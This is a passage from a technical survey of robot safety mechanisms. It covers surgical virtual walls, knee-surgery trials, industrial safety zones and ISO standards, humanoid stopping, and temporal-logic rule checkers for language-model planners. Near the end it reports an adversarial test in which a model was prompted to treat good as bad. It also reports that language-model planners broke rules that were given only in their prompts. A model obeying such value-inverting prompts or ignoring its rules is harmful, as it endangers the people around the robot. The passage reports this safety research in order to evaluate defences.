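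At 1 kHz, a common rate for such controllers, T is 0.001 seconds, so the 2,000 N/m wall needs damping of more than 2,000 × 0.001/2 = 1 N·s/m.

| Wall stiffness | Depth at 10 N | Damping needed at 1 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 N/m | 5 mm | 1 N·s/m |
| 10,000 N/m | 1 mm | 5 N·s/m |
| 20,000 N/m | 0.5 mm | 10 N·s/m |

The surgeon feels this damping everywhere, not just at the wall. At 10 N·s/m, moving the tool through empty air at 10 cm per second takes a force of 1 N. Damping simulated in software doesn't help meet the condition, because it has the same lag. Running the controller faster helps, since halving T doubles the permitted stiffness.

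The passivity condition is conservative because it has to hold for any passive hand. Abbott and colleagues asked people with large and small hands to try to make a wall unstable, and compared the results with predictions. A model that included the user's hand allowed considerably stiffer walls than the passivity condition.

Even a passive spring can be dangerous, because it stores energy. The 2,000 N/m wall holds ½ × 2,000 × 0.005² = 0.025 joules at a depth of 5 mm. If the surgeon lets go, that is enough to throw a 500 g tool back out at about 0.3 metres per second, ignoring friction. In *A Control Framework to Generate Nonenergy-Storing Virtual Fixtures*, Kikuuwe, Takesue and Fujimoto (2008) warn of such abrupt movements and propose a wall that behaves like very strong friction. It holds the tool still up to a set force. Above that force the tool can move, but the wall still opposes the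 motion and doesn't spring back. They designed it for cases in which the computer's boundary may be wrong and the surgeon needs a way through. However, a surgeon who is wrong about the boundary can also get through by pushing hard enough.

Virtual fixtures do not formally guarantee that the tool will stay out of the protected region. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) proposes a robot that cuts early tumours out of the digestive tract. It criticizes virtual fixtures for lacking this guarantee and instead uses control barrier functions, which limit how fast the tool can approach the boundary.

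### Walls in remote surgery

In remote surgery, the surgeon moves a handle at a console and a robot arm copies the movement inside the patient. The designer can put the virtual wall on either device, although only the arm can do harm. Abbott and colleagues summarize a comparison of the two designs. A wall on the handle was better at stopping the surgeon's commands, deliberate or accidental, from taking the arm into the forbidden region. A wall on the arm was better at resisting disturbances to the arm itself. Both comparisons took into account how closely the positions of the handle and arm matched, which affects the surgeon's sense of touching the tissue directly.

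A third design puts a software-only point, called a proxy, between the handle and the arm. The proxy follows the handle until it reaches the forbidden region, then stops at the surface while the handle keeps moving. The arm follows the proxy. If the arm is an admittance-type robot, this wall can be infinitely stiff, because the command to enter never reaches the arm. Abbott and colleagues conclude that the best choice probably depends on the task.

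### Trials in knee surgery

Virtual walls suit bone because it hardly changes shape between the scan and the operation. In a partial knee replacement, the surgeon removes the worn surfaces on one side of the joint and fits artificial ones, whose angle may affect how long they last. The Acrobot (short for Active Constraint Robot, according to The Engineer's *Robot knee surgery more accurate*) let the surgeon guide the cutter but restricted it to a volume defined in advance. Unlike a keep-out box, this approach specifies where the tool may go and forbids everywhere else, so nobody has to identify each thing that needs protection.

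Cobb, Henckel and colleagues (2006) tested the robot in a randomized trial with 27 patients and 28 knees, reported in *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement*. Surgeons operated on 13 knees with the robot and 15 conventionally. The main measure was the angle between the thigh bone and the shin bone, seen from the front on a CT scan. This angle was within 2 degrees of the plan in all 13 knees in the robot group, compared with 6 of the 15 in the conventional group. If the two methods were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur less than once in a thousand trials of this size. The robot operations took longer, typically by about 10 minutes according to *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*.

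*Seven year follow up of a PRCT* (Henckel, Alsop and colleagues, 2012) examined the 11 patients in each group who were still alive and had their original implants. The robot group averaged 183 out of 200 on a standard knee score, and the conventional group averaged 138. Three conventional patients had needed a total knee replacement because of pain, while one robot patient had needed further surgery after an injury. The results are encouraging, but the groups are tiny, and the study used a paired t test, an odd choice for two separate groups.

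The most widely used robot of this type is now Stryker's Mako. *Improved accuracy of component positioning with robotic assisted unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* (Bell, Anthony and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works. A technician builds a 3D model of the knee from a CT scan, the surgeon plans the implant's position on the model, and the software calculates the volume of bone to remove. The boundary of that volume becomes the wall. When the surgeon moves the cutter outside it, the arm resists and a warning sounds. If the surgeon forces the cutter further, it shuts off, like the protective stop of a factory arm. Acrobot surgeons had to fix the leg rigidly to a frame, but the Mako tracks markers attached to the bones and moves the wall with the leg.

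Bell and colleagues randomized 139 patients and had usable scans for 120 of them. They measured six angles, three for the part in the thigh bone and three for the part in the shin bone.

| Angle | Within 2° of target, Mako | Within 2° of target, conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Thigh part, from the side | 57% | 26% |
| Thigh part, from the front | 70% | 28% |
| Thigh part, rotation | 53% | 31% |
| Shin part, from the side | 80% | 22% |
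| Shin part, from the front | 58% | 41% |
| Shin part, rotation | 48% | 19% |

The Mako did better on every angle, although the difference for the shin part seen from the front was not statistically significant. Its figures are well below Acrobot's 100 percent, but Cobb and colleagues measured one overall angle by a different method. The Mako also controls only the cutting, while the surgeon cements the implant by hand and no virtual wall limits how it settles. The two groups received different implants, so the comparison isn't only between robotic and manual surgery.

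The best evidence on whether this precision helps patients comes from RACER-Knee, a trial of total knee replacement with results from August 2026. The trial involved 339 patients, 33 surgeons and 10 UK hospitals, according to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*. Neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who had received robotic surgery. Surgeons concealed this by making sham cuts on patients who had conventional surgery, where the robot's marker pins would have gone (Vaishya, 2026, *RACER-Knee Trial*).

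The robot reduced the average error in leg alignment from 2.8 to 2.0 degrees, but patients were no better off a year later. On a 0-to-100 score of how well they could forget about the artificial joint, the robot group averaged 49.2 and the conventional group 50.2. The confidence interval ruled out the 12-point benefit the trial was designed to detect. Robotic operations took 10.5 minutes longer and cost about £950 more. *Efficacy of MAKO robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty*, a meta-analysis, found better alignment and knee scores with the Mako but no significant difference in pain or in awareness of the joint.

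A wall can only enforce the plan, and surgeons don't yet know the ideal position for a knee implant. Edward Davis, one of the trial's two leaders, gave that as a reason for more research. For safety, the harms matter more than the scores, and 16 patients in each group had a serious adverse event. The trial was too small to reveal a difference in rare injuries. It also compared complete systems, including the scan, the planning software and the tracking, so it can't isolate the wall's effect.

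### Registration: matching the scan to the patient

The software defines the wall in the coordinates of the scan, but the saw cuts a patient on an operating table. Registration finds the rotation R and the shift t that convert one set of coordinates into the other. A point p on the planned boundary then belongs at

p′ = Rp + t

in the operating room. For the Mako, the surgeon pins markers to both bones and touches 40 points on each bone with a probe, and the software fits the scan to those points. Dretakis and Koutserimpas (2024), in *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty*, list ways in which this goes wrong. The probe can sink into soft cartilage, worn bone can distort the fit, and a marker can work loose during the operation. If a marker loosens before any cut, the surgeon can register the bone again. After the first cuts, the accuracy of the later ones suffers.

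An error in R moves the wall more at points farther from the centre of rotation. If R is wrong by 1 degree, a point 6 cm away is off by about 1 mm, in addition to any error in t. Making the wall stiffer holds the saw more firmly to the wrong surface without correcting the error.

In *Effects of knee center registration errors on reported alignment in robotic-assisted TKA*, Cheewasukanon, Jaruthien and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced errors in four cadavers, using a different robot, the CORI. Marking a landmark on the thigh bone 5 mm from its true position changed the reported sideways angle of the knee by about 1 degree, and 10 mm changed it by about 2.4 degrees. The larger error alone would exceed the 2-degree tolerance in the Acrobot trial. Bell and colleagues also found a few implants unexpectedly far from the plan. They suspected that the markers had moved slightly or that the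 scans had been processed incorrectly, but couldn't confirm either.

Such errors do reach patients. Rowe and Rowe (2026), in *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, reviewed 140 reports to the Australian regulator about joint-replacement systems, 45 of them about the Mako. Nine of the 45 described cuts beyond the planned limits. In one, cuts went 1.5 to 3 mm too deep although the haptic boundary was active, and the team had to restart the system and recalibrate the arm's position. Another six described registration or setup errors. In one of these, staff had assigned a scan to the wrong leg, but the team noticed before cutting. These counts don't measure how often failures happen, because manufacturers submitted nearly all the reports and nobody knows how many operations each robot performed.

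Even a perfectly registered wall can leave tissue unprotected. Dretakis and Koutserimpas point out that the Mako's model contains only bone. If a ligament or tendon lies in the saw's path within the permitted volume, the wall does not protect it, so the surgeon has to watch the knee as well as the screen. Restricting the tool to a permitted volume therefore protects unlisted structures only if they are outside that volume.

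### Tissue that moves

Soft tissue shifts when a surgeon touches it, so a wall based on an earlier scan is soon in the wrong place. Connolly, Ungi and colleagues (2025), in *Touching the tumor boundary*, built a wall that follows a breast tumour during surgery. The operator inserts a needle into the tumour and outlines the tumour on about 15 ultrasound images. Software wraps the outlines in a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. An electromagnetic tracker follows the needle, and the wall moves with the needle. The method assumes that the tumour moves without changing shape much, which is plausible because tumours are usually stiffer than the fat around them.

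The wall starts 4 mm outside the outlined volume. Two millimetres of this are the accepted clinical margin of healthy tissue, and the other two cover the tracker's error of 1 to 2 mm. The small robot can push back with at most 3.3 N, so a surgeon who presses with 10 N will push through the wall. Connolly and colleagues used the full 3.3 N because users could barely feel anything weaker while cutting.

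Six people removed artificial tumours from gel-wax models, with and without the wall. In the final round, two left clearly less tumour behind with the wall. The other four left similar amounts either way, and one of those removed the whole tumour both times. With the wall, people spent time feeling for the boundary with the tool, so the average operation took 13.9 minutes instead of 9.8. They also removed more of the model, 17.5 percent by weight instead of 15.2. Some of the tumour left behind consisted of small separate pieces that may not have been visible on ultrasound. The wall couldn't prevent cuts through these pieces, because they weren't in the outline.

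Cameras can update a virtual wall without a needle. In *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), a depth camera records a cloud of points on the patient's skin, and the software fits a small plane to the points nearest the expert's handle. A simulated spring and damper hold the handle at that plane, so the expert feels a virtual surface while the robot presses an ultrasound probe against the patient. A soft wall helps here because the give in the wall and the robot absorbs small errors in the match between the virtual surface and the patient's body.

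*Diffusion-based Virtual Fixtures* (2024) also starts from an incomplete and noisy point cloud, but it limits how hard the robot may press instead of forbidding contact. A user marks regions on the surface and assigns a contact force to each, and the software spreads those values smoothly over the surrounding surface. This approach suits organs that a surgeon has to touch but could easily damage.

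*Endoscopic Depth Estimation Based on Deep Learning* (2025) describes a way to turn endoscope images into "no-fly zones". One network outlines critical structures in the image, another estimates depth, and the controller places the outlines in a live 3D model. The survey presents this largely as a future possibility. Like the camera-based maps that motion planners use, such a model covers only visible surfaces, so an artery under fat has no virtual wall around it unless an earlier scan or ultrasound supplies its position.

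Touch can locate some boundaries that a camera can't see. *Autonomous Precision Milling of Biological Structures via Generic Anatomical Priors* (2026) describes a robot that cuts windows in the skulls of living mice, where the bone is only 0.27 to 0.51 mm thick and a fragile membrane lies just beneath it. A registration error of 0.3 mm could send the cutter through the bone. The robot therefore uses a standard anatomical model, fitted to each mouse, only to plan the cut. It judges how close it is to breaking through by probing the bone and looking for changes in the response.

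## Factory arms: safety zones that stop the robot

Nobody holds a factory arm while it runs its program, so nobody can feel a virtual wall the way a surgeon can. Engineers instead mark out safety zones around the arm, and a safety controller checks the arm's position separately from the motion program. If the arm breaks a zone's rule, the controller stops it rather than looking for another path, as planning software with keep-out boxes would.

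There are three common types of zone. The robot must stay out of a keep-out zone, must not leave a stay-within zone, and must not exceed a set speed inside a speed-limit zone. ABB's SafeMove manual, *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), describes how to set them up. The user draws a block at least 40 mm in size, then attaches supervision functions to it. A position function requires the robot to stay either inside the block or outside it, and a speed function sets a maximum speed inside it. The more capable versions of SafeMove allow 16 zones.

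A safety zone has no effect until a function is attached to it. In *Activating Safemove Safe Zone*, a thread on ABB's user forum, someone had drawn a zone, then validated and locked the configuration, but could still drive the arm out of the zone because they had forgotten to attach the position function. Another thread, *SafeMove Safe Tool Zone (STZ)*, concerns a robot that was meant to work in two adjoining stay-within zones. A reply explained that the robot must satisfy all active rules at once, so it would have to be inside both zones simultaneously.

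### Which parts of the arm the zone covers

In SafeMove, the user encloses the tool in up to four simple shapes, such as spheres and capsules. The position function checks these shapes against the zone, and a setting adds the upper arm to the check. For the rest of the robot, the user can limit the angle of each joint with a separate function.

Brooks Automation's *Safety Zones* describes zones that check only the tool centre point, a single point at the working end of the tool, so the arm's elbow can pass through a keep-out zone without stopping the robot.

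*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes an American machine operator who crossed a safety rail in 1984 to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back end of the robot crushed him. He had apparently thought that side was safe. A zone that tests only the tool point would not have detected the danger.

### What happens after a violation

ABB's safety controller triggers a stop within 4 milliseconds of a violation. The user chooses between two kinds of stop in advance, or can have the controller only send a signal. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes, and the arm may leave its programmed path as it slows. A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the arm along its path and then cuts the power. The controller monitors this braking and switches to category 0 if the arm slows too gradually. Universal Robots' *Glossary* also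 describes a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on while the safety system checks that the arm stays still.

After a position violation, an operator has to switch the robot to manual mode and steer it back to a permitted position. SafeMove suspends the zone stops in manual mode and limits the tool, wrist and elbow to 250 mm per second. Brooks Automation's controller accepts a manual movement only if it reduces the violation.

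ABB also provides software called SafeMove Assistant, which reads the zones and slows the arm to keep it within speed limits. It stops the arm with an error message before it enters a forbidden zone, but doesn't plan a path around the zone. ABB warns that the Assistant is not a safety function. If it fails, the safety controller still stops the robot.

### Stopping distance

The controller detects a violation only after the arm has crossed the boundary, and the arm then needs room to stop. If v is its speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration, the distance it travels after crossing is

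d = vt + v²/2a

An arm moving at 1 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds travels 10 cm before it begins to slow, and another 10 cm while braking at 5 m/s². The monitored boundary must therefore be at least 20 cm outside the hazard.

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 2.5 cm | 0.6 cm | 3.1 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 5 cm | 2.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| 1 m/s | 10 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
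| 2 m/s | 20 cm | 40 cm | 60 cm |

Doubling the arm's speed from 1 to 2 m/s triples its stopping distance. Where space is short, an engineer can put a speed-limit zone around a keep-out zone, so that the arm is already moving slowly when it reaches the keep-out zone.

Braking distance also depends on the robot, its load and its position, so ABB tells users to add the stopping time from the arm's specifications to the controller's 4 milliseconds. If the arm accelerates hard just before the boundary, its speed can overshoot and it will travel further. ABB warns that a fast arm can pass through the corners of a very thin zone without triggering any reaction, just as a planner can miss a thin blade between two checks.

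The 20 cm allows only for the robot's movement. During the whole 0.3-second stop, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers another 48 cm. SafeMove's zones don't account for where people are, so factories usually add light curtains or scanners that stop the robot when someone approaches.

### What "safety-rated" means

A safety function is useless if the fault that sends the arm off course also disables the function. A safety-rated function therefore has to meet requirements for how it behaves when parts fail. ABB lists four from the 2011 edition of the international robot safety standard, ISO 10218:

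- A single fault must not disable the function.
- Where reasonably practicable, the system must detect the fault by the next time anyone needs the function.
- The function must still work when the fault occurs, and the robot must stay in a safe state until someone corrects the fault.
- The system must detect all reasonably foreseeable faults.

These requirements correspond to Category 3 in ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems. This category is unrelated to the stop categories. Designers usually meet the requirements with two redundant channels that can check each other. SafeMove compares the position that the main computer ordered with the position that sensors measured at the motors. A difference greater than the normal lag indicates a fault. Two processors in the safety controller make these calculations in parallel. The motor sensors also have a built-in check, since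 each gives the sine and cosine of the motor's angle, whose squares should add up to about 1.

The performance level, from a to e, measures the function's reliability. SafeMove has level d, which allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists a rate of 4.63 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for a stop function at this level, or about one in 247 years of continuous operation. A thousand such arms running continuously would have about four dangerous failures a year. Such a failure hurts someone only if they need the stop before anyone finds the fault. The rate covers equipment failures but not mistakes in where the zones are drawn.

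Some products called safety zones do not meet this standard. Brooks Automation writes that only its speed-limit zones have the redundancy that Category 3 requires, and that its keep-out and stay-within zones lack it.

### The 2025 standards

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation in a work cell. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for four ways to limit a robot's motion: mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic, the last of which can change while the robot works. Other clauses cover limits on stopping time and distance, and a mandatory annex covers how to measure both.

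The 2011 edition required performance level d and Category 3 for safety functions in general, including software limits that protect people. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists two alternatives to this requirement in the new edition. Both require SIL 2, a roughly equivalent level on another reliability scale. One also requires tolerance of a hardware fault, and the other requires a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The failure rate of Doosan's stop function would slightly exceed that limit, but the function meets the performance level d and Category 3 requirement.

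Part 2 is more flexible. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, it largely replaces the single rule with a suggested default performance level for each safety function. Designers can use the default or determine the level through a detailed risk assessment. The US version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both parts of the ISO standard.

### A small system that doesn't recognize objects

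The main advantage of this design is that the safety controller works even when the planner is wrong. It checks the arm's position regardless of whether the command came from a fixed program, a motion planner or a VLA. If a neural network outputs the wrong motion for an instruction, the arm can still move only as far as the boundary plus the stopping distance. An arm controlled by a neural network might stop often, though. ABB warns that violations are more likely when outside software corrects the path during the motion, because SafeMove Assistant doesn't take those corrections into account.

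The system is also small enough to certify, because an assessor has to examine a controller that compares positions and speeds with fixed limits, not every path a planner could produce. Outside organizations have certified SafeMove's safety functions, but users must still test their own zones and lock the configuration. After changing a tool or rebuilding the work cell, they have to consider whether to update the zones and test them again.

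A safety zone is only a volume with a rule attached, so it stays put when the object inside it moves, as a planner's keep-out box does. If the gripper picks up a long metal bar, the bar can stick out beyond the shapes that represent the tool, and the controller won't detect the protruding part entering a forbidden zone. For one of its arms, ABB offers a function that checks the mass of a load by measuring the forces at the joints. It can distinguish a 1 kg load from a 5 kg load if the user has entered both, but not a knife from a spoon of the same weight.

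### When stopping is unsafe

Protective stops rely on a stationary robot being safe, which isn't always true. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Handling change during operation* gives the example of a robot that stops while holding a load in an area where a person may be. ABB warns that working under a joint that gravity can pull down may require performance level e, which SafeMove does not provide.

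A stop can also leave something trapped. ABB's manual for an older controller describes an arm that stops after a collision, then turns its power back on and reverses a short distance to relieve the remaining force. SafeMove doesn't reverse the arm after a zone violation, so somebody has to move it. Safety filters, which correct a command instead of stopping the robot, can avoid some of these situations.

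Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that engineers decide in advance how a robot should end each action if it loses permission to continue. For example, a robot carrying hot metal might finish lowering it into a holder, while a robot that hasn't picked anything up could stop at once. Engineers would test these plans by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved ending. They would also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. This seems sensible for robots with a few predictable tasks, but a robot that accepts any spoken request would need approved endings for far more situations.

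Humanoid robots make the problem worse, because a walking humanoid falls over if a stop cuts its power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the fail-passive gap. A humanoid's safe state is standing still, which requires its balancing software to keep running.

Ding and colleagues built a small work cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a light curtain across the open side. When someone breaks the beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a wireless command telling the robot to stand still. Engineers can assess the equipment up to that point with existing methods, and it can reach performance level e. But the robot receives the command on an ordinary computer and carries it out with balancing software whose failure rate nobody has established, so they don't claim that the complete system is certifiable.

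Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, try to predict whether a humanoid can stop safely. Their emergency stop runs a fallback controller that brings the robot to a stable standing position. For any state x, including the robot's posture and motion, they define

V(x) = the probability that a stop starting in x succeeds

A stop succeeds if the robot reaches the standing position within a time limit without falling, having a forbidden collision or exceeding a joint limit. Sun and colleagues simulated stops from many moments in a task and trained a neural network to estimate V. Stopping was easy from most of those moments, so they concentrated further simulations on the states where the network's estimates were poor. They then used the network on a real G1.

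The network triggers the stop itself when its estimate falls below a chosen threshold, before the robot reaches a state from which it can no longer stop safely. If the threshold is 99 percent, a stop that begins at the threshold still fails about one time in a hundred, even if the estimate is perfect. The network also works only for the task and surroundings it was trained on. Ding and colleagues point out that it provides a probability rather than a certifiable guarantee.

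ISO is drafting a safety standard for industrial humanoids, which do not have a finished one yet. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. The draft reached the committee stage in 2026. A second part will cover how to install these robots in workplaces.

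## Rule checkers: forbidden actions and orders of action

A safety zone can keep an arm away from a person, but it can't stop the arm from handing someone a knife blade first, because the gripper may be in the same place whichever end it offers. Similarly, pouring coffee is a mistake if the cup is lying on its side. These prohibitions concern what the robot does, so engineers usually enforce them in the task plan, where each action has a name and the planner keeps a list of facts.

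### Forbidding actions in a symbolic plan

A symbolic planner can use only the actions in its library, so the simplest way to forbid one is to delete it. If the library has separate actions for offering a knife handle first and blade first, an engineer can delete the blade-first action. But if the library has a single "give the knife" action and the motion planner chooses the knife's orientation, deleting that action stops the robot from handing over knives at all.

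Pouring is wrong only in some circumstances, so it needs an extra precondition. Normally the robot must hold the jug above the cup before it can pour. If an engineer adds the precondition "the cup is upright", the planner will include a step to set a fallen cup upright first, provided it has an action for that. The planner treats the added precondition like a physical limit, so if it can't meet the precondition, it finds no plan.

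A precondition restricts only one action, though. Wiping the counter, lifting a pan or putting down a tray could each bring the gripper into contact with a hot stove. A rule against touching the stove would need a precondition on each of them, and on any similar action added later. It is easier to require at every step that the gripper isn't touching the stove, so that the planner rejects any state that breaks the rule, whichever action led there. This works only if the action models are complete. If the model of wiping doesn't list contact with the stove among its effects, the planner can't detect the violation.

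Rules about order also depend on the past. A robot that has handled raw chicken must not touch the salad until it has washed its gripper, but the planner's list contains only current facts. An engineer can add a fact such as "the gripper is dirty" that becomes true when the robot handles raw chicken and false when it washes the gripper. Alternatively, temporal logic can express the order directly.

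### Two formulas and an automaton

A formula in linear temporal logic is true or false of a whole sequence of steps. The rule against touching the stove is

G ¬touch_stove

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". A plan satisfies the formula if the gripper doesn't touch the stove at any step. The pouring rule is

¬pour W upright

where W means "weak until". The formula forbids pouring until the first step at which the cup is upright. If that never happens, the robot can still comply by never pouring. The handover rule for the mug used a stronger operator, U, which also requires the awaited event to happen.

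Software can turn such a formula into an automaton, a set of states with instructions for moving between them. The automaton for the pouring rule needs three states and starts in "waiting".

| Current state | Facts at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Cup not upright, no pouring | Waiting |
| Waiting | Cup upright | Released |
| Waiting | Cup not upright, pouring | Violated |
| Released | Anything | Released |
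| Violated | Anything | Violated |

Suppose the cup is lying on its side and a planner proposes to pick up the jug, hold it over the cup and pour.

| Proposed action | Pouring? | Cup upright? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the jug | No | No | Waiting |
| Hold the jug over the cup | No | No | Waiting |
| Pour | Yes | No | Violated |

The checker computes the last row before the robot moves, so it rejects the pour and the automaton stays in "waiting". The planner can instead put the jug down and set the cup upright, which moves the automaton to "released", then pick up the jug again and pour.

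The formula has a flaw, however. Once the cup has been upright, the automaton stays in "released" forever. If someone then knocks the cup over, the robot can pour coffee onto the table without breaking the rule. What most people mean by the rule is

G (pour → upright)

which requires the cup to be upright whenever the robot pours. "Until" suits conditions that the robot needs to meet only once, such as reading the label before giving someone a medicine.

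Researchers also use automata to score robots. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for household and kitchen manipulation, bases its rules partly on US guidance on workplace safety and food hygiene. An ordinary automaton can record only one violation per run, because it never leaves the "violated" state. *SafeManip* therefore gives each rule a recovery condition that resets the automaton, so it can count repeated violations and measure how long each lasts. *MANIGUARD* (2026) also monitors rules at every step but never intervenes, which lets it score safety separately from task success.

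### The Safety Chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a software "chip" that uses an automaton to check the actions of a robot whose planner is a language model. A person writes rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas.

One of their examples is a rule against picking up a pie before putting the fish in the fridge. GPT-4 first finds the words for objects and places. The software matches each one to the object with the closest meaning in a fixed list, which in this case turns "fish" into salmon and "fridge" into freezer. It then replaces the objects with letters, and GPT-4 translates the simplified sentence, "Don't pick up A before putting B in C", as

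¬grabbed(A) U in(B, C)

Finally, the software puts the objects back, joins all the rules with "and", and builds an automaton.

The expert's check matters because one of the sample translations in GPT-4's own prompt is backwards. The English sentence forbids going to B without having picked up A, but the formula forbids picking up A before going to B. If A is a pair of oven gloves and B is the oven, the formula would let the robot go to the oven without the gloves, but not pick them up until it gets there.

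During a task, the language model proposes one action at a time. The software works out how the action would change the facts and discards it if the automaton could no longer reach an accepting state. The software also checks what happens partway through an action. In one example, walking to a bedside table took the robot past a lamp and through a hallway, and each triggered a rule about where the robot had to go later.

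Discarding an action doesn't change the model's prompt, so the model is likely to propose a similar one again. GPT-4 therefore writes an explanation of the violation, which the software adds to the prompt as an error message. Only the automaton checks for violations, because Yang and colleagues consider language models too unreliable to do so.

In their longest example, the robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. The model first proposed walking to the bedside table, but a rule required the robot to visit the bookshelf before that. It then tried to pick up the book without first turning on the coffee machine, as another rule required. The checker also rejected the model's first attempt to finish, because the robot still had to visit the television and put the mail on the office table, and its second, because the robot had not visited a statue. The final plan had 17 actions,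 compared with five in a sample plan without the rules.

To satisfy the coffee machine rule, the model had the robot touch the machine, and the checker then let the robot pick up the book. The system apparently counted a touch as switching the machine on. A real machine might have stayed off without the automaton registering a violation.

### Tests in simulation and on a robot

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five rules per task. One set of rules covered only which rooms the robot entered, in what order and how often. The other included grabbing, opening, switching on and placing objects. The comparison agents used the same language model, either without the rules or with the rules in its prompt. "Success" means reaching the goal, and "safety" means breaking no rule.

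| System | Rooms: success | Rooms: safety | Objects: success | Objects: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Correct formulas almost guaranteed the perfect safety scores, because the automaton that blocked actions also defined what counted as a violation, and the simulator supplied the true state of every object. Enforcing the rules barely affected success, which is a more informative result, although the researchers had made sure that every task was possible under its rules. Mistranslated rules reduced both safety and success, since a wrong formula can allow a forbidden action or block a permitted one.

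The researchers then used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, for two tasks with up to ten rules each. The Safety Chip again had a safety rate of 100 percent, with a success rate of 98 percent. Putting the rules in the prompt gave the same success rate but only 34 percent safety, and with more than five rules the robot broke at least one every time. In three further tests, the rules made the task impossible. The Safety Chip stopped the task, while the other systems continued and broke the rules. The researchers assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures, so these tests measured planning rather than the safety of the whole robot.

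### Rules that stay active while the arm moves

The Safety Chip checks named actions, but an arm can also break a rule within an action, for example by carrying a full mug over a laptop. *STeP* (2026) addresses this with signal temporal logic, which applies operators such as "always" to measured quantities. If d is the distance to a wine glass, the rule

G (d ≥ 5 cm)

has a margin as well as a true-or-false answer. The margin, called robustness, is the smallest value of d − 5 cm along the path. A path that comes within 7 cm of the glass has a robustness of 2 cm, while one that comes within 4 cm has a robustness of −1 cm and breaks the rule.

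A vision-language model turns the instruction into such formulas, which remain active throughout the movement. Spatial rules directly affect the planned path, while the software monitors rules about time and logic. The tests used LIBERO-Constrained, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with added rules, and a real UR3e arm. In simulation, the added rules were often broken by both a small VLA called SmolVLA and a version of the system that turned the rules into costs. The cost version is the more useful comparison because it kept the same high-level reasoning and method of execution, so its failures suggest that the explicit rules made a difference.

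Engineers can also apply temporal logic to a learned policy without retraining it. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), the policy proposes several short sequences of movements. The software scores each sequence by the automaton states it will probably lead to, and picks the best. If the user names a region to avoid, the software can then adjust the chosen sequence to increase its robustness. Learned safety filters can also enforce an order of steps.

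### Constitutions: rules in plain language

A different approach leaves the rules in English and asks a model whether an action breaks them. In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and argue that language models have now made programming such rules possible. Their team at Google DeepMind puts a list of rules, called a constitution, at the start of the model's prompt.

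The team generated many of the rules from pictures of imagined accidents. They gave a model an ordinary photo from a home or office, and it suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table. An image generator added it. The model then described several situations in which a robot might encounter the scene, listed good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

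In another process, a model repeatedly generates a case in which following a rule would be wrong and amends the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids injuring a human, which could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimize harm.

The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model's judgements match people's. It combines the edited photos with situations based on US hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas, some from science fiction. The model receives a situation and an instruction, and answers whether the instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. Random answers would be right about half the time.

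Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested an adversarial condition, in which they prompted the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two-line "good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
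| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3 percent is the average of the two figures in the last row. Without the adversarial prompt, this novella-length constitution improved accuracy by only about 4 points over no constitution, and the two-line rule did slightly better. Some of the gain may also come from the wording of the question, because asking whether an instruction is undesirable is more ambiguous than asking whether it breaks a rule. The long constitution helped much more when the model's own values were unreliable. A model can check a specific rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" without judging what is good.

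### The Gemini Robotics models of 2026

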